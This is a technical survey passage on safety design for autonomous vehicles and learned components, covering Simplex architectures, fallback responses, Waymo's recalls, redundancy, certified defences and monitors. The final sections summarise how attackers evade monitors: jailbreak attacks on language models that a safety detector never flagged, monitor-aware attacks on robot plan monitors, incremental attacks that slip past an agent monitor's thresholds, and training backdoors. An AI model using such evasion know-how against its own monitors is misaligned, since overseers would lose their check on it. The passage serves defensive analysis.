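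An upstream function supplies the obstacle detector's input, for example by preparing the sensor data. A fault in this function can make the network miss an obstacle. In Perception Simplex, the safety channel does not depend on the function, so it still brakes, and the probability of an unsafe command is zero. If the safety channel also used the function's output, the same fault could disable both detectors. The probability of an unsafe command would then be p_O times the probability that the fault misleads the safety channel, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the values above. Synergistic Simplex therefore prohibits the safety channel from using upstream outputs.

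Bansal and colleagues currently exclude from the safety channel any output of a function that depends on the obstacle detector, such as the planner. Feeding this output back would create a loop in the graph, and the proof covers only a single pass from sensors to command. Using it would also be risky because a path planned without an obstacle the detector missed already contains the error that the safety channel is supposed to catch.

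### The simulator experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA simulator. The learned part was TransFuser++, a single network that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands, from Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*. The roads had no traffic and the weather was clear. To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. In one experiment the obstacle stood in the car's lane, and in the other it stood in the next lane, close to the car's. Each design drove ten times in each experiment:

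| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex (lane link only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane: collisions per run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Own lane: routes completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Next lane: collisions per run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next lane: routes completed | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Next lane: time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety designs prevented every collision. No car completed the route, because the researchers ended a run once emergency braking stopped the car.

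The second experiment measures unnecessary braking, since the obstacle was not in the way. Perception Simplex failed to finish nine of ten runs, while Synergistic Simplex failed to finish three of ten. If the runs were independent and the designs equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Driving with the lane link was still far from normal, with unnecessary stops in three of ten runs and successful runs that took 44% longer than with the network alone. The times for the two safety designs can't be usefully compared, because Perception Simplex finished only one run.

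Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The case for safety depends on the proof and its premises, and the experiment mainly shows that the software implements the design.

TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the link to the planner separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of the 39 routes (74%) that had a missed obstacle in its lane. The researchers do not report how many collisions occurred or how many routes the same planner would have completed without the link. The link helped only when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone, so the planner may be partly responsible for the result.

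Nobody has tested the two links together, although they could affect each other. If the safety channel triggers replanning and the new plan is a lane change, the neighbouring lane becomes the car's own lane halfway through the manoeuvre. An obstacle in that lane that previously required only releasing the accelerator then requires braking, which may start too late.

### How well the premises hold

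The guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues argue that it also covers obstacles moving away from the car, so it suits motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It does not hold for approaching obstacles. In the worked example, the car needs 3.7 seconds to stop from 19.1 m/s. A vehicle coming towards it at 10 m/s covers 37 metres in that time, so the car would have to detect it at 77 metres instead of 40.

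The proof for Synergistic Simplex inherits this assumption from Perception Simplex, but the lane link makes the design depend on it more heavily. If the network misses a pedestrian standing at the edge of the next lane, Perception Simplex may well stop the car. Synergistic Simplex releases the accelerator and drives past, which is safe only if the pedestrian doesn't step out.

Both designs also depend on working sensors. In the CARLA test, the network and the safety channel both used lidar data. A fault that removed returns from one part of the scene could both hide an obstacle from the safety channel and remove half of the network's evidence.

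The third premise, correct lane detection, is the most doubtful. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection comparatively mature and liken it to the brakes, which every such design has to trust. But engineers can test brakes to a required failure rate, whereas lane detection here is another learned component, which can fail on scenes unlike its training data. *WZPlanner* (2026), which describes a learned path planner for roadworks, reports that its lane detection had an F1 score of 0.97 in familiar simulated towns and 0.50 in unfamiliar ones, where it found only 52% of the lane lines. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), a small robot steered by a lane-detection model crashed because of shadows on the floor.

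Bansal and colleagues also argue that using detected lanes for safety adds no new way to fail, because a car with faulty lane detection would already be unsafe and might drift into oncoming traffic. This argument is less convincing for the network they used, TransFuser++, which does not steer by its lane map. The lane map is a by-product of training. The network computes its path from internal values, with the help of map positions that mark the centre of the lane about every 30 metres. Jaeger and colleagues show that the path and the lane map can disagree. In one example, an earlier version of the network mapped the road quite accurately while planning a path into the opposing lane.

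Conversely, the car can presumably drive properly while its lane map is wrong, in which case p_L is close to zero. If the network then misses an obstacle, Perception Simplex stops the car, but Synergistic Simplex fails in a new way, with probability p_O p_S, or 0.4 with the example values.

### Two outputs of the same network

In TransFuser++, lane and obstacle detection share an encoder, the large first part of the network, which turns camera and lidar data into internal values. Jaeger and colleagues trained this encoder on lane markings, vehicle boxes and several other tasks at once. If it misrepresents part of the scene, both outputs can be wrong. Bansal and colleagues state that the two detections are independent, which is correct by their definition because neither output feeds into the other.

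The definition covers only paths from one output to the other, not a shared source. The safety channel may not use the encoder's output directly, because the encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector, but it still receives information from the encoder through the lane output. A fault in the encoder can therefore make the network miss an obstacle and also give the safety channel wrong lane information. The ban on upstream functions was meant to prevent this kind of double failure. To close the gap, the definition would have to exclude any function that shares a learned ancestor with the obstacle detector, which would rule out the lane output of TransFuser++.

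How often the outputs fail together has to be measured. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) studied a network with one encoder and separate output stages. They altered 100 images to disrupt segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. The most damaging attack reduced the segmentation score by 87% and also cut the score for object detection, which it did not target, by 38%. Other attacks harmed detection less, and one even improved it by 9%.

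These figures are evidence against independence, but they do not measure the risk in ordinary driving. The images were altered deliberately, segmentation includes much more than lanes, and altered images sometimes fool separate networks too. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues instead that disrupting several tasks at once is harder than disrupting one, so an intact output may still prevent an accident. Both can be right, because even occasional joint failures weaken the guarantee. If the lane output is wrong in one in ten of the cases where the network misses an obstacle, the guarantee fails in a tenth of the cases the safety channel is meant to handle.

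The CARLA experiment could not detect this problem because the researchers replayed recorded commands instead of making the network itself fail, so the missed obstacle was unrelated to the quality of the lane output. A more informative test would collect scenes in which the network actually misses obstacles and count how often its lane map is also wrong.

Sharing an encoder saves computing time and lets related tasks learn from each other. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that systems in which vehicles pool their sensor data most often combine object detection and map segmentation in one shared network. Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a separate encoder for each type of sensor, and compare this to the car industry's requirement that redundant parts be free of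 common-cause failures. However, their design merges the encoders' results before producing any output, so the later layers are still shared.

A safer source of lane information would be a separate network, or a method that needs no camera. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (2025) describes a method that finds lane markings with lidar alone. It works reliably up to 40 metres, or 25 metres in bad weather, but has trouble with worn markings and merging lanes. If the safety channel used only obstacles that it could assign to a lane, the 25-metre range would lower the highest safe speed in the worked example from 69 to 52 km/h. The channel could instead treat every obstacle beyond that range as being in the vehicle's lane, which would keep the limit at 69 km/h but bring back some of the unnecessary braking.

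## Continuing or stopping safely after a fault is detected

After detecting a fault, a system has to bring the machine into a state where it can safely remain, and it has to do so before the fault causes harm. Synergistic Simplex falls back on braking, and its proof assumes that braking is safe. That assumption does not always hold, because a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

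A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its function. An industrial robot that locks its joints when its light curtain fails is fail-safe. An aircraft's flight controls must be fail-operational because the aircraft needs them until it lands. A driverless car is in between, since it needs working brakes and steering only until it has parked.

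### The time between a fault and harm

In automotive engineering, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time from when a fault occurs until it could cause harm. Within that interval, a monitor has to detect the fault, the decision logic has to choose a response, a backup has to take control, and the brakes or steering have to act.

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s), which eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* gives as a common limit on the freeways that the company's cars use. Its main computer hangs, and a stationary queue of traffic is 120 metres ahead. With plausible values for each step, the backup needs 84.6 metres to stop the car:

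| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor notices missing heartbeat signals | 0.10 s | 2.9 m |
| The decision logic selects emergency braking | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| Control passes to the backup computer | 0.10 s | 2.9 m |
| Brake pressure builds up | 0.25 s | 7.2 m |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² | 4.83 s | 70.1 m |
| Total | 5.33 s | 84.6 m |

The car stops about 35 metres short of the queue. Braking takes 70.1 metres, so the steps before it can take at most (120 − 70.1) / 29 = 1.72 seconds. Here they take 0.5 seconds. If the monitor waited 1.5 seconds to confirm the fault instead of 0.1, it would raise fewer false alarms, but the car would hit the queue at 28 km/h.

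A backup can have less time to take over steering than braking. If the computer hangs as a car travelling at 29 metres per second enters a bend with a radius of 750 metres, and the wheels stay straight, the car drifts (29t)² / (2 × 750) metres sideways in t seconds. A car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.8 metres on either side, so it crosses the line after 1.2 seconds. The backup must act earlier than that, because the car keeps drifting while the backup steers it back.

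### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

The following table compares responses for the same car, but with no queue ahead. We assume that pulling over takes two five-second lane changes followed by gentle braking at 2 m/s², and that a driver starts to brake hard three seconds after the fault.

| Response | What must still work | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | 85 m | 5 s |
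| Pull over onto the hard shoulder | Brakes, steering, and a view ahead, to the side and behind | 515 m | 25 s |
| Slow to 50 km/h and take an exit 2 km ahead | Most of the driving system | 2,000 m | Over 2 minutes |
| Finish the trip on a full backup | A second complete driving system | Rest of the trip | Rest of the trip |
| Driver takes over and stops | Manual controls and an attentive driver | 157 m | 8 s |

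Stopping immediately requires the least from a damaged system, so it is the natural last resort. It works well for a car on a quiet street at 30 km/h, but on a motorway the stopped car is an obstacle until someone removes it. A driver approaching at 29 m/s, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 114 metres to stop. They would hit the stopped car if a bend hid it until they were 100 metres away.

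*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, gives similar cases in which stopping can be dangerous: when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a patient's leg may leave the patient stuck. The survey concludes that no single response is safe everywhere, and that the right one may be to move to whichever state carries the least risk in the current task.

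Pulling over leaves the car in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but requires it to perceive traffic for another 25 seconds. If the fault has disabled the side cameras, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping. The system therefore needs to identify what has failed as well as detect the fault.

A full backup can avoid the stop, but it costs roughly as much as a second driving system. Ending the trip early still makes sense, because the car no longer has a backup. If the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 25-second pull-over is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. During another hour of driving, the chance is 10⁻⁴, over 140 times as high.

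Human takeover needs the least extra hardware, but it relies on somebody who may not be paying attention. In the first example, with the queue 120 metres ahead, a driver who began to brake after three seconds would hit it at 76 km/h. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that people provide limited protection when they learn of the problem too late or lack the information, time or authority to act. A remote operator also depends on a radio link. Remote help can work well for a car that has already stopped and needs guidance to continue, but it is poorly suited to hazards that require a response within a second.

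### Slowing down when the system is unsure

Reducing performance can be useful before anything has definitely failed. Fenn and colleagues examine value overriding, a method Groß and colleagues proposed for cars in 2022. A learned component estimates a quantity, such as the grip between tyres and road, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the estimate with a worst-case value.

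Suppose the car can detect obstacles 100 metres ahead and takes 0.5 seconds to react. If the estimated grip allows braking at 6 m/s², it can drive at up to 114 km/h and still stop within that distance. If the system flags the estimate as unreliable and uses 2 m/s² instead, the limit drops to 68 km/h. The car can still continue its trip, so a false alarm delays the passengers but doesn't strand them.

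The method needs a worst-case value that engineers can establish independently. They can measure the grip of ice, but a missed pedestrian has no obvious worst-case value. The method also relies on the component's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is no help when the component is highly confident but wrong.

In an adaptive version, the threshold depends on how risky the situation is, so the car accepts more uncertainty when the road seems safe. Fenn and colleagues object that recognising a safe situation usually requires solving the same perception problem. They also consider the method unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because aviation rules require margins for unforeseen conditions and the method reduces those margins to gain performance. That objection seems weaker for a car that would otherwise drive with no such adjustment.

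### Who decides that the primary has failed

In the basic backup design from aviation, the primary component has to detect its own failure, and there is little evidence that a learned component can. Conventional software can often check its own result, for instance by squaring a computed square root to confirm that it gives the original number. A pedestrian detector has no comparable test, because checking a report of no pedestrians means looking for them again with the same weights.

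The backup or a separate monitor can make the decision instead. This works when a computer has gone silent, but the backup or monitor can also be wrong. If the cable that carries the heartbeat breaks, the backup may wrongly classify a healthy primary as failed, and both channels may then send commands to the steering. Designers must therefore ensure that the actuators accept commands from only one channel at a time, for instance by having the backup cut the primary's connection before taking over.

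To catch wrong answers from a learned component, the decider needs an independent view of the situation. Fenn and colleagues describe a variant in which a separate sensor detects conditions known to degrade the network, such as poor light, but developers can list only the conditions they know about. Another variant checks the network's output against criteria for a safe result. A network on fast hardware may deliver its answer before the monitor has processed the same moment, so the monitor compares the answer with an older scene.

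The choice of primary also affects how rigorously engineers must build the backup. Aviation guidance lets designers build the primary to the strictest level, DAL A, and a sufficiently independent backup to DAL C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that designers could reverse the order for a learned primary, with the backup at DAL A. If the backup seldom takes over, it may need only a "limp home" capability, such as flying level to the nearest runway.

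### Faults hidden in an unused backup

An idle backup can break without anyone noticing, leaving the system with only one working channel while its operators believe it has two. If the backup fails at a rate λ and engineers test it every T hours, the average probability that it is broken when needed is about λT/2, as long as λT is small.

Suppose a backup brake fails once in 100,000 hours. If the car tests it at the start of each one-hour trip, the probability that it is unavailable is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If only a mechanic tests it, once a year after 4,000 hours of driving, the probability is 0.02. If the primary brake fails once in 10,000 hours, the car loses both brakes at a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour with the test on every trip and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with the yearly test, which is 4,000 times higher. E-Gas requires its shut-off test in every driving cycle for the same reason.

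Tests of backup systems can miss some faults. A brief self-test can show that a backup brake builds up pressure, but probably not that it can stop a fully loaded car from 65 mph. Running a backup computer continuously reveals when the computer crashes, but not how well it would drive, because the car doesn't carry out its commands. To assess its driving, developers can compare its proposed commands with what the primary computer did, or let it drive regularly under controlled conditions.

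Testing each part separately also misses common causes of failure, such as shared calibration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists this among the dependencies of redundant components. If a mechanic enters the wrong camera alignment into both computers, both will pass their self-tests but misjudge the edge of the road by the same amount.

### Backup systems at Waymo and Mercedes-Benz

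Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a fail-operational car in its public safety report. A second computer always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. The car has two braking systems, either of which can stop it, and two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies. It also has independent collision avoidance systems, which slow or stop the car if the main system does not detect or respond to an object in its path.

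In this design, the backup computer determines whether the primary has failed, so the primary does not have to detect its own failure. The second brake and steering motor protect against random hardware faults. Only the collision avoidance systems address mistakes by the main driving software, and they help only when there is an obstacle the vehicle could hit.

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz use two complete sets of driving software, or stacks, in the CLA. According to NVIDIA's announcement of January 2026, a learned end-to-end stack does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the time that an evaluator hands control to the classical stack when its confidence in the learned one is low. This arrangement provides the diversity that duplicate computers lack, but its value depends on how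 well the evaluator detects the learned stack's mistakes. The system assists a driver, who must supervise it and remains the final backup.

These documents show how the companies designed their cars, but not how much safety the backups add. Measuring that would require at least counts of how often each backup took over, failed to take over when needed, and intervened without cause. Neither company's description includes these counts. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure compares the whole service with human drivers, so it cannot separate the effect of a second brake from the effects of better driving software or careful route selection.

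### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

Waymo's freeway recalls of 2026 are a good test of what backup hardware can and cannot do. Waymo filed the main official record, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in July. It covers 3,871 vehicles and the events of that spring. Rivers and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, report the later events from a second filing in November.

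| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
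| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Later stopped freeway driving and began work on another remedy |

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, saying they had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic, and Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries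 from the closed-lane events that led to the November recall.

The July filing states that a car may enter a construction zone because it is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it fails to recognise the zone, or both. The form's separate field for the cause is blank, and the filing does not specify which explanation applies to which of the May events. It also does not mention a failed computer, brake or steering motor.

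Duplicate hardware cannot fix either of the stated problems, because both copies would run the same software. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, which is consistent with a systematic fault.

The two explanations call for different remedies, however. A diverse detector could help a car that fails to detect the cones, but if the car detects them and ranks another hazard as more urgent, the second channel would help only if it could also overrule that decision. Collision avoidance might not react in either case, because a closed lane can be physically empty. A lidar channel like the one in Perception Simplex would detect no obstacle between two cones and let the car through.

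Waymo's June update addressed both explanations by improving recognition and giving construction zones more weight against other hazards. It also introduced a degraded mode in which the car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Halving the speed from 29 m/s would cut the braking distance from 70 to 18 metres, so slowing down is sensible under uncertainty, but the mode doesn't help if the car fails to detect a possible construction zone. The company also improved its identification of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Advance notice of closures is valuable because it doesn't depend on the car's cameras, though it cannot cover an unplanned police roadblock.

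Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June, so the update did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether it reduced the rate would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it, not just the number of incidents. The November recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, including those with a newer generation of the driving system. Its remedy was still in development when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared.

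Two other recalls concern what a car does after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop. The second recall of November followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

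Waymo's interim remedy for both the floods and the closed lanes was to restrict where and when its cars may drive. For the floods, NHTSA records that Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps. For the closed lanes, Waymo removed freeways from the service. These restrictions put the whole fleet in a degraded mode. They protect against the stated defects without requiring any car to recognise a flood or a cone, but passengers lose all freeway trips, including the great majority that would not have passed a construction zone.

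## How redundancy and monitors hold up under deliberate attack

Unlike random faults or difficult scenes, an attacker can study a system's protections and look for an input that defeats them all at once. Failure rates measured on ordinary data are therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform under attack.

Suppose two different detectors each miss a pedestrian in 0.1% of ordinary images, and both miss the same pedestrian in one image in a million. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that the detectors fail on input x, the risk in ordinary driving is an average over the images the cameras happen to record:

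E[θ_A(x) θ_B(x)] = 10⁻⁶

The risk under attack is the maximum of θ_A(x) θ_B(x) over all inputs the attacker can create. If one printed pattern makes both detectors fail, that maximum is close to 1, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer matters. Redundancy helps against an attacker only if it makes such inputs impossible or much harder to find.

### Access, knowledge and goal

A threat model specifies an attacker's access, knowledge and goals. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for robots, vehicles and similar machines. Some attackers alter objects in the scene. Others interfere with a sensor's signal, or tamper with training so that a hidden trigger later makes the model misbehave. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker does not. The goal may be to hide an obstacle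 or to make a car stop for no reason.

A defence that works against one kind of attacker can fail against another. For example, voting among three computers stops an attacker who controls one of them, but not someone who wears a jacket that fools the detector running on all three.

A fair test must also let the attacker know the defence. Anyone can buy a car and take it apart, so its maker cannot rely on secrecy. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured how much this knowledge matters for robots whose model writes out a plan before acting. Its monitor raises an alarm if the plan and the action do not match. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of normal cases, the monitor caught every simple attack that swapped one object in the plan for another. It caught only 1.7% of attacks that took the monitor into account, so it flagged them less often than normal behaviour.

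### Identical copies

Identical copies of a model protect against an attacker who can reach only one of them, for example to flip bits in its memory. They do not protect against a manipulated image, which causes the same error in all of them. If all the copies load their weights from the same file, one tampered update corrupts every copy.

### Different models

An attack transfers if an input made to fool one model also fools another. Attackers can therefore develop an attack using their own model and use it against a system they have never examined.

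Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested how well ensembles resist transfer. The models were intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi used one neural network to prepare eight types of attack, each of which altered malicious records so that they would pass as normal, and then tried them on other models and on ensembles:

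| Defence | Altered records that passed as normal |
|---|---|
| Single models, average of 15 | 56% |
| Ordinary ensemble, majority vote | 60% |
| Ordinary ensemble, averaged scores | 55% |
| Ordinary ensemble, learned combination | 52% |
| Single models trained on attacks, average | 25% |
| Ensemble trained on attacks | 3% |

The ordinary ensembles were about as easy to evade as an average single model, although they did very well on unaltered traffic. Voting cannot help when an attack fools most of the members, and the most successful attack type got past ordinary ensembles up to 98% of the time. (The study's abstract gives the starting point as 41% instead of 56%, without explaining the difference.)

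Training on attacks made a large difference, but the 3% is probably optimistic. The ensemble had trained on the same eight attack types it faced in the test. It stopped seven completely but let through 27% of the eighth. The attacker also did not adapt to the new ensemble, and the study altered numbers in traffic records without checking that real traffic could produce them. Training on attacks did not always help, since for one attack type the single models trained this way let through 39% of altered records, compared with 9% for the ordinary ensembles.

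A second model can also check the first. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this with classifiers that screen text for harmful requests. Of 49 manipulated texts that got past the first classifier, a different one flagged 37 (75.5%), and the best alternative flagged 93.9%. The attacker in that test had not targeted the second classifier. When the attacker took the second classifier into account, the pair blocked the attack on 70% of prompts, while another pair blocked it on only 30%. How much protection a second model adds therefore depends heavily on which two models the designer combines.

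### Reasoning about conflicts instead of counting votes

Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, replaced voting with abductive fusion, which looks for the most complete set of detections that fit together:

1. For each detector and class, the developers store typical internal values from the training data. A small model learns to estimate, from the distance to these values, how likely a detection is to be wrong.
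2. In operation, the system flags detections that are probably wrong.
3. It then decides which detectors to trust for which classes. It accepts as many detections as it can while keeping contradictory labels below a set limit.
4. If an object still has several possible labels, the system takes the one from the most confident detector.

The researchers combined six detectors, each trained on simulated aerial images from a different weather condition. Their attack forced three of the six to give an object the same wrong label. They measured the results with the F1 score, averaged over 15 test sets:

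| Method | No attack | 90% of objects attacked | Time per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best form of majority voting | 0.64 | 0.35 | – |
| Abductive fusion, exact | 0.63 | 0.42 | 264–349 s |
| Abductive fusion, fast | 0.64 | 0.37 | 2–20 s |

Abductive fusion was about as good as voting without an attack and better under a heavy one. Most of the advantage came from the exact version, which took four to six minutes for each test set. The fast version took 1.4 to 3 milliseconds per object, which might suit a moving vehicle, but gained only 0.02 over voting. With one detector for ordinary images and one for infrared, both versions scored 0.67 without an attack, the same as voting. When the attack made one of the two detectors wrong on 90% of objects, the two versions scored 0.40 and 0.41, compared with 0.38 for voting.

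The attack was designed to defeat voting, so these results do not show how abductive fusion would fare against an attack aimed at it. Leiva and colleagues also used the correct answers to remove every detection that matched no real object, which a system in service could not do. Their attack changed labels but did not hide objects, which matters because a car can still brake for a pedestrian it mistakes for a cyclist but not for one that no detector reports.

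### Fusing several sensors

Combining a camera with radar should make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to fool two sensors that work on different physical principles. Whether it does depends on how the system merges the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion models on recorded drives, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. The attacks disturbed one sensor at a time and used no knowledge of the models.

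Strong blurring of the camera images cut the accuracy of both object detectors by about 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%, and the most damaging radar attack cut it by 8%. Camera attacks also raised one model's average error in estimating distance to about five times its normal value, while radar attacks raised no model's error by more than 21%.

The 25% may understate the damage. Several different kinds of blur left the detectors with almost the same score, and stronger blur hardly lowered it further. This is probably because the researchers altered images from only the front camera, one of six on each car in this dataset. The detectors may have missed nearly everything straight ahead while still detecting objects to the sides and rear.

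The resistance to radar attacks is also a sign of weak redundancy. If losing 70% of the radar points makes almost no difference, the radar contributes little and cannot replace the camera. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. If an attack hides a car from the camera, the car never becomes a candidate, and the system discards the radar's correct measurements of it.

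A system with separate channels, such as Mobileye's, avoids this weakness because the radar and lidar channel can make the car brake without confirmation from the camera. The attacker then has to deceive both channels, which is harder but possible, since *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier physical attacks on systems that combine camera and lidar.

### What certified multi-sensor defences cover

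A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. Unlike defences that work only until someone invents a better attack, it also holds against new attacks, as long as they stay within those limits.

*COMMIT* certifies that a system will detect the vehicle ahead however that vehicle is turned, or wherever it stands, within a given range. It uses randomised smoothing, which runs the model many times with random noise added to the camera and lidar data and takes the median answer. The developers test closely spaced positions, for example every 0.1° of rotation, and use the noise to cover the positions in between. Let M_x and M_p be limits on how much the image and the lidar data can differ from those at the nearest tested position, and σ_x and σ_p the strengths of the noise. The median confidence at any position in between is then at least the q-th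 quantile of the confidence at one of the tested positions, where

q = Φ(−√((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²))

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the image differs by 0.3 times its noise level and the lidar data by 0.4 times theirs, the root is 0.5 and q is 0.31. The median is therefore certain to stay above 0.8 if, at every tested position, at least 69% of the noisy runs give a confidence above 0.8.

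Huang and colleagues tested four models in 62 simulated scenarios for each kind of movement. The table shows the share of scenarios in which they could prove that the model detects the vehicle with a confidence above 0.8, and that its box overlaps the true one by more than half:

| Model | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: detection | Turned up to 30°: box | 10–15 m away: detection | 10–15 m away: box |
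|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs had certified results in every column. Fusion did not always help, since the camera alone did better than CLOCs at detecting turned vehicles, and FocalsConv had no certified results when the distance varied. A zero does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. For example, at 10 to 15 metres, SECOND still placed its box well in 81% of scenarios at the worst position found, but the method could not prove it.

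The certificates hold with 95% confidence and cover only the position of one vehicle in simulated scenes. They do not cover a pattern painted on the vehicle, a blurred lens or false lidar points.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead considers an attacker who can change only a limited number of pieces of data, but can change them in any way and in both kinds of input at once. The system draws many small random samples from the input, classifies each one and takes a vote. If the attacker has changed only a few pieces, most samples contain none of them. The attacker cannot alter the result if the winning answer's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − s), where s is the probability that a sample contains no changed piece.

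In one test of *MMCert*, a system classified emotions in video clips with sound. Each sample contained 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If the attacker changes eight frames of each kind, *s* is 0.61, so the winner needs a lead of 0.78. *MMCert* certified more than 40% of the clips at this level, while an earlier method certified none. With ten changed frames of each kind, *MMCert* certified none either, though an attacker could not necessarily change every answer. The required lead rises to 0.93, and the system drew only 100 samples. Even a unanimous vote therefore proved only that the winner's true share was above about 0.91, which was not enough to guarantee that lead. With more samples, *MMCert* could have certified some clips.

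The method has also been applied to finding the road in camera and depth images, where the certificate covers changes to a limited number of pixels. A blurred lens changes almost every pixel, so the certificate does not cover it.

### Monitors that check the input or the output

The input image is the network's most exposed part, and a monitor that examines the same image shares that weakness. An attacker can search for an image that fools the network and keeps the monitor's score below the alarm threshold.

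An attack can evade a monitor without targeting it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that ranks unsafe inputs well above safe ones in ordinary tests. An attack aimed only at the language model succeeded for 98% of 50 harmful requests on one model and 94% on another, and the monitor flagged none of them. A ranking score measured on a fixed set of inputs doesn't show how well a monitor holds up against an attacker who can keep changing an input until its score falls below the threshold.

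Monitors that check physical limits are harder to evade completely. *ConfGuard* (2026) guards language-model agents that plan maintenance for industrial machines. It was tested against an attacker who knew every threshold. When the attacker tried to do as much damage as possible, the monitor stopped the attack before any harm occurred on any machine. When the attacker stayed within the limits and had only one opportunity, the damage could not exceed a proven maximum. But when the attacker stayed within the limits and could adjust the plan repeatedly, the attack had a success rate of 0.638. Small steps that are each within the limits can add up to a large change, so a designer also has to restrict how far the system may drift over time.

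### Attacks that cause needless stops

Any safeguard that can stop a machine also gives an attacker a way to stop it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz and Kwiatkowska, 2021) demonstrated this for networks that hand over to a fallback whenever a program cannot certify their answer. An attacker who tampered with the training could greatly reduce the number of answers the program could certify, so the fallback had to handle most inputs. The attacker did not need to get a wrong answer past the program.

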